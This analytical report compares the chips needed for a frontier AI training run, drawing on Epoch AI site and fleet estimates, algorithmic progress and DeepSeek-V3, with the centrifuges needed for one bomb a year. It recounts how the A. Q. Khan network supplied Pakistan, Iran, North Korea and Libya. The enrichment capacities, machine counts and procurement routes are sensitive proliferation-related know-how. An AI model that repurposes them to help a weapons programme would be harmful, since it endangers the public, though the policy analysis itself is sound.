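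Even a company with hundreds of thousands of chips may publish a model trained on only a few thousand. Microsoft has one of the five largest sites, but Lockwood reports that it trained MAI-Base-1, the model underneath MAI-Thinking-1, on 8,192 GB200s, about 21,000 H100e. The main phase of training took 459 hours of productive running and 51 hours of overhead, at about 20 percent utilisation. It covered 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), and the model used 35 billion of its trillion parameters on each. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total.

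At the high end, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in 2025 that the largest run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. No site in the table is that large. The current frontier run probably lies between these extremes, and the example of 146,000 H100e is nearer the lower end.

### Chips and H100-equivalents at Abilene

Oracle installs chips for OpenAI's use in eight buildings at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe, the company building the campus, disclosed 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips per building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 B300s there on 1 November 2026, on top of roughly 100,000 GB200s in the first two buildings. The total is about 403,000 chips, which Epoch counts as 1,019,000 H100 equivalents. At 72 chips to a rack, they would fill about 5,600 racks.

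Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the growth of the site:

| Date | Buildings operating | H100e | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 |

Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch inferred that the other two were complete from how long the earlier ones had taken, so the firm figure is the six buildings' 764,000 H100e, or about 302,000 chips. One building's 50,000 GB200s could finish the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 115 days at 40 percent utilisation.

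Chinese sites show the opposite pattern, with more chips than H100e. On 6 November, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 112,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100e. It estimated that another Huawei site, in Wuhu, had about 173,000 chips of four kinds, equivalent to 53,000 H100e. Almost half were H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Wuhu had more than three times as many chips as one Abilene building but less than half the computing capacity. Epoch had put Wuhu at 97,000 H100e until 6 November, when it revised its estimate of which chips were inside.

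The example run would take roughly 194,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for 100 days, assuming 40 percent utilisation and Epoch's earlier rate for Horinger of about 0.75 H100e per chip.

### What a developer needs besides the final run

Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, which produce the released models, made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates are 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The rest went to smaller experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

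These percentages measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. Spending is the better guide to the number of chips, because a developer needs a chip even while the chip sits idle between experiments.

Suppose a developer does the example run once a year. The run uses 146,000 H100s for 100 days, the same chip time as 40,000 H100s for a whole year. If that is 9.6 percent of the developer's R&D compute, as at OpenAI, all its R&D takes about 417,000 H100s running all year. With Z.ai's percentage, the total would be 326,000, and with MiniMax's, 177,000. These percentages cover all of a company's final runs, so a developer that trains several models a year would need a larger total if one of them took a run of this size.

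Serving users takes still more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. With the same split, the developer with 417,000 H100s for R&D would need about 835,000 in total, nearly six times the number needed for the training run.

Anthropic gives serving a smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. With that split, the developer in the example would need no more than about 630,000 H100s.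 Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low share for serving partly reflects a shortage of compute.

The fleets of the leading developers were already of this size or larger at the end of 2025. Epoch's estimates count the chips each company used, whether it owned or rented them:

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Multiple of the example run |
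|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each type draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending gave a similar result. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each company's computing goes to its AI lab rather than to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

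All five fleets are probably much larger now. Epoch cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects this to mean about four times the computing capacity of a year earlier. OpenAI would then have around 7 million H100e. Anthropic's filing doesn't state how many gigawatts it has or how its capacity is divided among chip types, so it cannot confirm the forecast.

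CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one developer to match the leading American runs. The gap between 146,000 chips and a fleet of a million or more suggests that this concentration is not sufficient, because a developer with only 146,000 chips would have to stop its experiments and stop serving users for 100 days while it trained the model.

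Still, such a developer could exist. If it used the same chips for research during the rest of the year, the final run would take 27 percent of its annual computing, not far above MiniMax's share. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments because it learns from the leaders what works. They note Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own. The evidence is thin, because Z.ai is also behind the frontier and spends about as large a share on experiments as OpenAI, and MiniMax's own figure falls to about 12 percent without its video models. But if the explanation holds, the number of chips needed for a single run is close to the minimum for a follower with few users, while a developer at the frontier that has to discover what works for itself needs four to six times as many.

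## Does the number needed stay the same?

The number of centrifuges needed to make one bomb a year changes slowly, because physics fixes the amount of enrichment work and only better machines or richer feed can reduce the number. The number of AI chips needed depends on which model the buyer wants to match. Matching the current frontier training run takes about twice as many chips each year, or more, while matching an older model's performance takes a fraction of the chips it took the year before.

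### Centrifuges: slow gains on a fixed task

Enriching natural uranium for one significant quantity will take about 5,400 SWU in 2036, as it does now, but the output of each machine changes. Iran's record gives some idea of the pace. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) dates Iran's first full cascade of IR-1s to March 2006. Iran began testing the IR-2m in 2009 but did not use a cascade of them for production until 2020. It unveiled the IR-6 in 2010 and started producing with it in 2021. Output per machine rose from 0.8 SWU a year for the IR-1 to about 6.6 for the IR-6, an eightfold gain in 15 years, or 15 percent a year. At that pace, the number of machines needed per bomb halves every five years.

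Iran claims 20 to 24 SWU for its IR-8 and 40 to 50 for its IR-9. If those claims were true, 110 to 270 machines would be enough for a bomb. But Iran had only one IR-9 under test in early 2021, and its claims for earlier models were too high. The IR-9 is also about five metres tall, and longer, faster machines need very precise engineering or they break apart.

Richer feed cuts the count much faster, but it doesn't reduce the total work, since centrifuges have to make the feed first.

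### Matching the frontier takes more chips each year

The formula for a training run also gives the growth in its chip count. If utilisation stays the same, then

growth in chips = growth in total FLOP ÷ (growth in speed per chip × growth in run length)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Chips have become about 1.41 times as fast each year, and frontier runs about 1.4 times as long. So the number of chips grows by

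5 ÷ (1.41 × 1.4) ≈ 2.5 times a year

Older data show slower growth. Epoch AI broke down the growth since 2018 and found that the number of chips per training run rose by a factor of 1.69 a year, while training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 rather than 5. Rahman starts from a Google model trained on 800 chips in 2016. Llama 3.1 used 16,384 in 2024, so the number grew by a factor of only 1.46 a year between the two.

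The requirement grows faster when measured in H100e, because the unit already accounts for better chips. It grows by a factor of 3.6 a year (5 divided by 1.4). The largest sites have grown nearly as fast. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. When Epoch varied its data to allow for errors, that factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. The largest site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, and Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million. Epoch doesn't expect a much larger site until late 2027, when it projects one with 3.5 million H100e, followed by one with 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

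Longer runs have kept the count down so far, but there is a limit to how long a run can usefully last. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date. Starting it T years earlier gives the developer T years of computing, but on chips and with methods that are T years old by the end. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year and that computing per dollar rises 1.35 times. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the longest useful run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is the same as Epoch's median, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027, give or take two years. To keep compute growing fivefold after that, developers would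 need about 3.5 times as many chips each year instead of 2.5.

A buyer who cannot get better chips can usefully train for longer, because it gains nothing by waiting for them. If only the methods improve, the same formula gives a limit of 10.9 months, so that buyer could do the run with about a fifth fewer chips. If methods improved tenfold a year, however, the longest useful run for a developer with access to new chips would be under five months, and the number of chips needed would rise accordingly.

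The requirement may not keep growing this fast. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed for frontier runs is growing 3.6 times a year. The leading developers can make up the difference by taking a larger share of the chips, but Epoch AI points out that once those developers hold most of the chips, their growth depends on total production. Growth may already have slowed. In July 2026, the largest run in Epoch's records was still the run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) had released a year earlier. Larger runs may have gone unreported, but Epoch AI has remarked that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

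### Older capabilities take fewer chips each year

The share of a site needed to train an old model falls even if nobody improves the method. According to Lee, the site in Atlanta that could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's a month in late 2025 could do about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Three years after GPT-4's training, repeating it would therefore have taken little more than 1 percent of one site's capacity over the same period. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch's later projections give that site 890,000 H100e in February 2027, enough for about 55 a month.

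Better methods reduce the number of chips needed as well as the share of a site. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly factor.

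Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They measured how much the score rises with training compute among models built by the same recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better recipes. Their central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, or 9 if they follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. The factor of 6 could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mainly because only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to show the effect of compute. Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

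*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) considers only models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. It fits a line through these models for each score to estimate how fast the compute needed falls. The median line gives a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives 60. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

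A review of such estimates published by Epoch AI found a range from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and he describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Some of the lines are based on a handful of models, and a few imply absurd factors such as 30,000 a year. Developers often don't disclose their training compute. They can also tune a model to do well on a test without making it equally good at anything else, which would make progress look faster than it is.

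Applied to the example run of 146,000 H100s for 100 days, the central estimates give these counts for a model of equal capability:

| Basis of the estimate | Factor per year | Range | H100s after one year | H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 54,000 | 20,000 |
| Combined tests, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 | 24,000 | 4,100 |
| Combined tests, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 | 16,000 | 1,800 |
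| Overall guess from the review | 10 | 2–50 | 14,600 | 1,460 |
| Expectation for catch-up models | 20 | 2–200 | 7,300 | 365 |

The bottom right-hand corner of the table is the most doubtful part, because some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. But a developer that relies on distillation needs few chips only because another developer used many to train the larger model, and it needs access to that model.

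Gains from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the training run. *Efficiency vs Capability* and most of the estimates above use one rate of progress for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain since 2012 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data, both of which it finds help large runs far more than small ones. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, the paper suggests that better algorithms may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20 in ten years, less than the factor of 32 that better hardware would have provided.

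*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In its data on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. At the frontier, more compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the top models' compute rose about 5,000-fold. Both results can be right, because *On the Origin* looks at changes in algorithms, while Mertens and colleagues count anything that helps a small model do well, including better data and learning from larger models. If that is the explanation, much of the saving for a small cluster comes from data and other people's models rather than cleverer training.

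*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large runs. But it suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to find methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### What DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips show

The best-known example of a small run is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, training used 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, so the run lasted about 57 days. The model used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, between a sixth and a seventh of GPT-4's total.

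The two models came out 21 months apart. If they were equally good, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most tests, so the true factor was higher, but we can't tell how much higher from one pair of models. The difference in chips is larger than the difference in FLOP, since DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s. Most of the extra difference comes from hardware, because an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, which is about three times as fast as an A100.

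DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. Its report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff costs and treats the chips as rented by the hour, although a company under export controls may have to buy them. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the year's R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million at the same hourly price. That is still cheap by frontier standards, but a government that saw only the 2,048 chips would have underestimated the programme.

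DeepSeek later reported using 512 H800s for R1, a reasoning model built on top of V3. This was only an additional phase of training, so the figure doesn't mean that a whole model now needed a quarter as many chips as V3. DeepSeek's hardware for later models is less certain, and some reports claim that it included chips the company was barred from buying.

### Replacing machines that break or age

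A programme also needs new machines to keep the same number running. Centrifuges spin fast enough that a flaw in a rotor or bearing can destroy them. Iran planned for such losses, and the 2015 agreement allowed it to replace failed machines with stored ones. If a tenth of the 5,060 IR-1s operating at Natanz had failed each year, the roughly 13,000 in storage would have lasted 25 years. Voûte and Lincy say that neither ordinary losses nor the sabotage at Natanz in April 2021 seems to have reduced the total number of IR-1s by much.

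Accelerators fail too. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, and attributed 58.7 percent of them to the chips. At that rate, about a tenth of the chips would have a fault each year, although some faults can be fixed by restarting rather than replacing the chip.

Age matters more, because chip speed grows by 41 percent a year, which makes a new chip about four times as fast as one that is four years old. The old chip still works, but it takes up space, power and network connections that a better chip could use. Computing per dollar has risen even faster since 2023, by 49 percent a year. Large companies therefore replace working chips, while a buyer who can't get new ones has good reason to keep the old ones running.

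The table shows how many new machines each programme would need over the next year if, each year, a tenth of centrifuges fail and a quarter of accelerators fail or become too old to be worth running. Both rates are assumptions. Accelerators are counted in H100e.

| What the programme wants to keep | Machines now | Left after a year | Needed after a year | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb's worth a year, with IR-1s | 6,000 | 5,400 | 6,000 | 600 |
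| One bomb's worth a year, at 5 SWU per machine | 1,080 | 972 | 1,080 | 108 |
| A run that matches the frontier | 146,000 | 109,500 | 521,000 | 412,000 |
| A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 109,500 | 146,000 | 36,500 |
| A model of the same capability, at 2.7 times a year | 146,000 | 109,500 | 54,000 | 0 |

The programme would need 412,000 H100e, or about 163,000 GB200s, if the example run starts at the frontier, training compute grows fivefold and the run lengthens from 100 days to 140. Without the longer run, it would need 620,000 H100e. These numbers cover only the final run.

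A centrifuge programme can therefore carry on with a small supply of parts or a store of spares, but a developer trying to stay at the frontier must add nearly three times its existing computing capacity each year. Changing the assumed failure rate makes little difference, because the developer would still need 375,000 H100e even if no accelerator failed or aged.

### What happens to a control when the target moves

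The growth in the computing needed for a frontier model helps a government trying to keep a rival from matching the frontier. A stock of chips large enough for the whole frontier run this year would provide 28 percent of what the frontier takes next year and 8 percent the year after, even if every chip kept working. A control that starts late or leaks for a while can therefore still succeed if it later restricts the yearly supply. Smuggled centrifuges lose much less of their value, because the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb does not grow. The skill of making them also lasts, and Voûte and Lincy argue that no agreement can reverse what Iran has learned about building better machines.

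A government that wants to deny others a particular capability, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, is in a worse position. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size and requires all but the smallest clusters to be in monitored data centres. As methods improve, a dangerous model can be trained below the limit, so governments have to lower it. Later, the run fits on clusters small enough to be exempt from monitoring. If one consumer chip were eventually enough, controls on computing would probably stop working altogether. Barnett, who works at MIRI, therefore wants the agreement to restrict both chips and research that makes training more efficient.

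How much time a control gains depends on the type of programme. Suppose a control leaves a buyer with a tenth of the machines it needs. A state with 600 IR-1s instead of 6,000 would take ten years to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb, if it replaced the machines that failed. The delay is proportional to the shortage because each year's enriched uranium adds to the last. A developer with 14,600 H100s instead of 146,000 could wait for training methods to improve tenfold and then train a model as good as the one it originally wanted. If methods improved by a factor of 2.7 a year, it would wait 28 months. The wait would be a year at a factor of 10 and about nine months at 20. Frontier models would have improved by then, which matters a great deal if the developer wants to compete but doesn't matter if it only wants that one capability.

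Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves makes such a control hard to plan. Methods would have to become 146 times more efficient for 1,000 H100s to reproduce the example model in 100 days. That would take five years at the lowest central estimate in the table and 20 months at the highest.

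## How did states obtain thousands of centrifuges despite controls?

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea mostly built the centrifuges themselves, with designs, sample machines, parts, special metals and machine tools from abroad. They eventually ran far more centrifuges than anyone had sold them. Libya tried to buy nearly a whole plant and never enriched any uranium.

All four programmes depended on Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1970s and later sold centrifuge technology to the other three countries. He dealt mainly in the P-1 and the more powerful P-2, the first centrifuge models that Pakistan used in large numbers.

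| State | What it got from abroad | What it ended up with |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Stolen designs, then parts and tools from foreign companies | A plant producing weapons-grade uranium |
| Iran | Designs, and between 2,000 parts and 500 complete P-1s | More than 18,000 IR-1s by November 2013 |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines | About 2,000 machines in 2010 |
| Libya | 20 P-1s, parts for 200 more, two P-2s and many parts for another 10,000 | No working cascade |

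### Pakistan buys parts

In the 1970s Khan worked for Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company. According to the Acronym Institute, he left in 1976 with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The institute suggests that the list may have mattered more than the designs. Pakistan developed its P-1 centrifuge from a Dutch design and its P-2 from a German one.

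When governments tightened their export controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan began to buy individual components instead of entire units, and built factories to make as many parts as it could, according to Fitzpatrick (2007) in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*. It also sought unfinished parts, which the controls did not always cover. Fitzpatrick, who edited *Nuclear Black Markets*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier on A. Q. Khan, counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that dealt with Khan. He says that buyers for programmes like Pakistan's often paid up to 50 percent above the market price.

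Pakistan still needed foreign suppliers after it began making its own centrifuges. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Fitzpatrick told reporters in 2007, three decades after Khan's return, that the country still relied to some extent on smuggling to maintain its weapons programme.

### Iran copies the P-1

Khan began helping Iran in 1987. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, report that in the mid-1990s his network sent Iran 500 P-1 centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's own programme. They estimate that 500 machines could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. That is probably too high, because at 5,400 SWU per bomb each machine would have to deliver 2.7 SWU a year, and Iran later got only about 0.8 from the same design. At that rate, the 500 machines would have made about 7 percent of a bomb's worth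 a year.

The IAEA's figure for Iran's imports is much smaller. Voûte and Lincy quote it as "about 2,000 components and some sub-assemblies" between 1985 and 2002. That is hard to reconcile with 500 machines, which would contain about 50,000 parts, since a centrifuge has roughly 100 different components. By November 2013 Iran had installed more than 18,000 IR-1s, its version of the P-1, so even 500 imported machines would have been less than 3 percent of the total.

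Iran took much longer to learn how to make a centrifuge than to make centrifuges in quantity. It first tested one successfully in the late 1990s, about ten years after Khan first helped it, and completed its first full cascade in 2006. In early 2007 it had two cascades of 164 machines each at its main plant at Natanz. By November it had 18 cascades, with 2,952 machines in total.

Domestic production still needed imports. According to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*, the IISS concluded in 2007 that Iran had built its own buying network, at least as large as Khan's. In 2011 United Nations experts listed "choke point" items that Iran needed for its centrifuges and could not make at the time. Iran told the IAEA in 2008 that it was learning to make its own cascade equipment, such as vacuum pumps, but it was still trying to buy foreign pressure gauges in 2013. Voûte and Lincy think these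 items are probably no longer choke points.

Limited manufacturing skill also affected the design. Voûte and Lincy cite an Iranian contractor who told the IAEA that domestic workshops could not make the full P-2. He simplified it to a shorter machine with a single carbon-fibre rotor, which spun more slowly and enriched less. By 2018 Iran claimed to have a factory that could make rotors for 60 IR-6s a day. Two weeks' output would equip a plant of about 820 machines, enough for one bomb a year. But in May 2025 Iran was operating 2,552 IR-6s, or six weeks' output at the claimed rate, so the factory either could make far fewer rotors than claimed or ran far below its capacity for most of those years.

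North Korea bought even less from Khan. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) puts his deliveries at about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment around 2000. Ten years later Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a North Korean plant that appeared to have about 2,000 machines running. North Korea had also bought goods abroad through its own channels.

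### Libya orders a million parts

Like Iran, Libya began with old P-1s, receiving 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more in 1997. It then tried to buy a plant. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) records that Libya received two P-2s in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. The order included the piping, vacuum equipment, power supplies and everything else the machines needed.

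Libya's order for about 10,000 P-2 centrifuges came to roughly a million parts, at about 100 per machine. Each P-2 can deliver 5 to 6 SWU a year, so the plant could have produced 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, enough for 9 to 11 bombs from natural uranium. Albright and Hinderstein also estimate about ten bombs a year. For one bomb a year, Libya would have needed about 1,000 machines, or 100,000 parts.

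No single factory could have made all this without attracting attention. The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or individuals supplied the enrichment programme, including Germany, Japan, Malaysia and South Africa. About half a dozen workshops made the key components. SCOPE, a Malaysian company, made fixed aluminium parts. These were 15 percent of all the parts, which would be about 150,000 for the full order. Turkish workshops assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. Tradefin, a South African company, built equipment to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw it off.

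Reports differ on how many centrifuges the South African equipment was meant to support. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges that could have produced material for several bombs a year, but 1,000 P-2s would make enough for only about one. Libya told the IAEA that its engineers had studied supporting equipment for all 10,000 machines in another African country. The larger number fits the claim of several bombs a year better.

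The price is uncertain too. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that when he told the Libyans Khan had charged them $100 million, they replied that they thought it was $200 million. That is $10,000 to $20,000 per centrifuge ordered, though the total may also have covered other goods, such as uranium gas and a weapon design.

On 4 October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China*, sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. The factory had already sent three shipments, and the authorities missed another container on the same ship. That container reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the government had renounced its weapons programme, and Libya reported its arrival, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of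 the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004).

The seizure was one reason for that decision. According to SIPRI's *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons*, Libya had already offered to give up its weapons in secret talks with Britain, and the United States later joined those talks. The captured parts then gave the two governments proof they could use in the talks without exposing their informants.

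### What a small count does for smugglers and investigators

A thousand centrifuges take up little room. The IR-2m, an Iranian machine descended from the P-2, is about 1.6 metres tall with a casing 25 centimetres wide, so it takes up about 0.1 cubic metres. A forty-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres. Two containers could hold the 1,080 machines that make material for one bomb a year, and 15 could hold 10,000, before allowing for packing and the rest of the plant. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the nuclear equipment that Libya surrendered, including its centrifuges, weighed 55,000 pounds, or 25 tonnes. One large lorry can carry about that much.

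A larger order does not necessarily require more suppliers. A workshop that can make one kind of bearing for 1,000 machines can usually make it for 10,000, given enough time and metal. The number of workshops depends more on how many kinds of part the machine contains than on how many machines are ordered, which helps explain how Khan could offer a plant for ten bombs a year with about half a dozen key workshops.

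This arrangement had a weakness, however, because every centrifuge needs every kind of part. Tradefin tried and failed to make the P-2's maraging steel rotors. Libya received large quantities of other P-2 components but no rotating parts, so its only complete P-2s were the two samples. An inspector who counted only components would have thought the programme was well under way.

Investigators also benefited from how specialised the parts were. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* lets us follow a single component. In 2001 SCOPE's predecessor bought aluminium blanks for the housing of the P-2's motor and had them sent to a company in Switzerland for machining. The housings then went to Turkey, where another part of the network inserted the motors, and on to Libya. In 2004 President Bush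 was photographed in Tennessee holding one of the housings.

IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on Libya's centrifuge equipment, although Libya said it had never put uranium through its centrifuges. Pakistan gave the agency centrifuge parts for comparison in 2005. The comparison supported Libya's explanation that the particles had come with the used equipment it imported.

Most of this tracing took place after the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein note that the network had traded for more than two decades despite many hints, and that the United States often put other interests ahead of stopping Khan. Parts that a centrifuge expert would recognise could look ordinary to the people making them. SCOPE's owners, for example, seemed unaware of what the network was doing. South Africa and Turkey both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet neither enforced its controls well,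 and companies there could buy from other member countries with almost no checks. Informants inside the network exposed the Libyan order.

### Why Libya failed and Iran succeeded

Libya struggled to build centrifuges long before the *BBC China* was intercepted. When Khan first offered to sell the technology, in 1984, a Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked the people and industry to use it. A foreign expert spent about a decade helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge and left in 1992 without a working one. Libya agreed to buy P-1 technology around 1990, but a United Nations embargo in 1992 left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai, and some of it went to Iran.

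After the 1997 delivery, Libya took until 2000 to test a single P-1 successfully. It then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when it packed up the equipment to move it for security reasons. In January 2004 inspectors found the P-2 parts still in unopened boxes. Libyan engineers had trained abroad in welding, machining and quality control, but Libya said they had received no practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

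Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that "the Libyans didn't seem very competent at this." Much of the record rests on Libya's own statements, and its first account omitted its early dealings with Khan. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that these omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability.

Even with 10,000 working centrifuges, Libya would soon have run out of feed. It had imported yellowcake (uranium concentrate) containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough for about 250 bombs, but could not convert it into the uranium hexafluoride gas that centrifuges need. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas from the network and received about two, enough for less than a quarter of one bomb.

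Iran had the same supplier and first machine as Libya, but it spent years testing single centrifuges, then small groups, then full cascades. It learned to make the parts and changed the designs of those it could not make as drawn. Its programme, unlike Libya's, could therefore survive the loss of Khan's network.

Libya also planned to learn to make centrifuges itself. Its order included a machine shop to make spare parts and more centrifuges after the first 10,000 arrived. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Fitzpatrick went further in 2007 and said Libya might have had a bomb by then. Both estimates assume that someone would have solved the rotor problem and that Libya would have found much more uranium gas. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, because Libya gave up only a year after P-2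 parts began to arrive in large quantities.

### Do controls still matter once a state can build its own?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology can no longer keep states from making centrifuges. The basic machine dates from the 1960s, and he believes that nearly every state could now build it without foreign help and without materials that other countries could withhold. If he is right, blocking shipments of centrifuges or their parts would not stop a determined state.

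Kemp's evidence comes from the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and from once-secret American and British studies. According to his account, reported by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, a team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide mastered a simple centrifuge within 15 months in one American project. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians and as little as $20 million.

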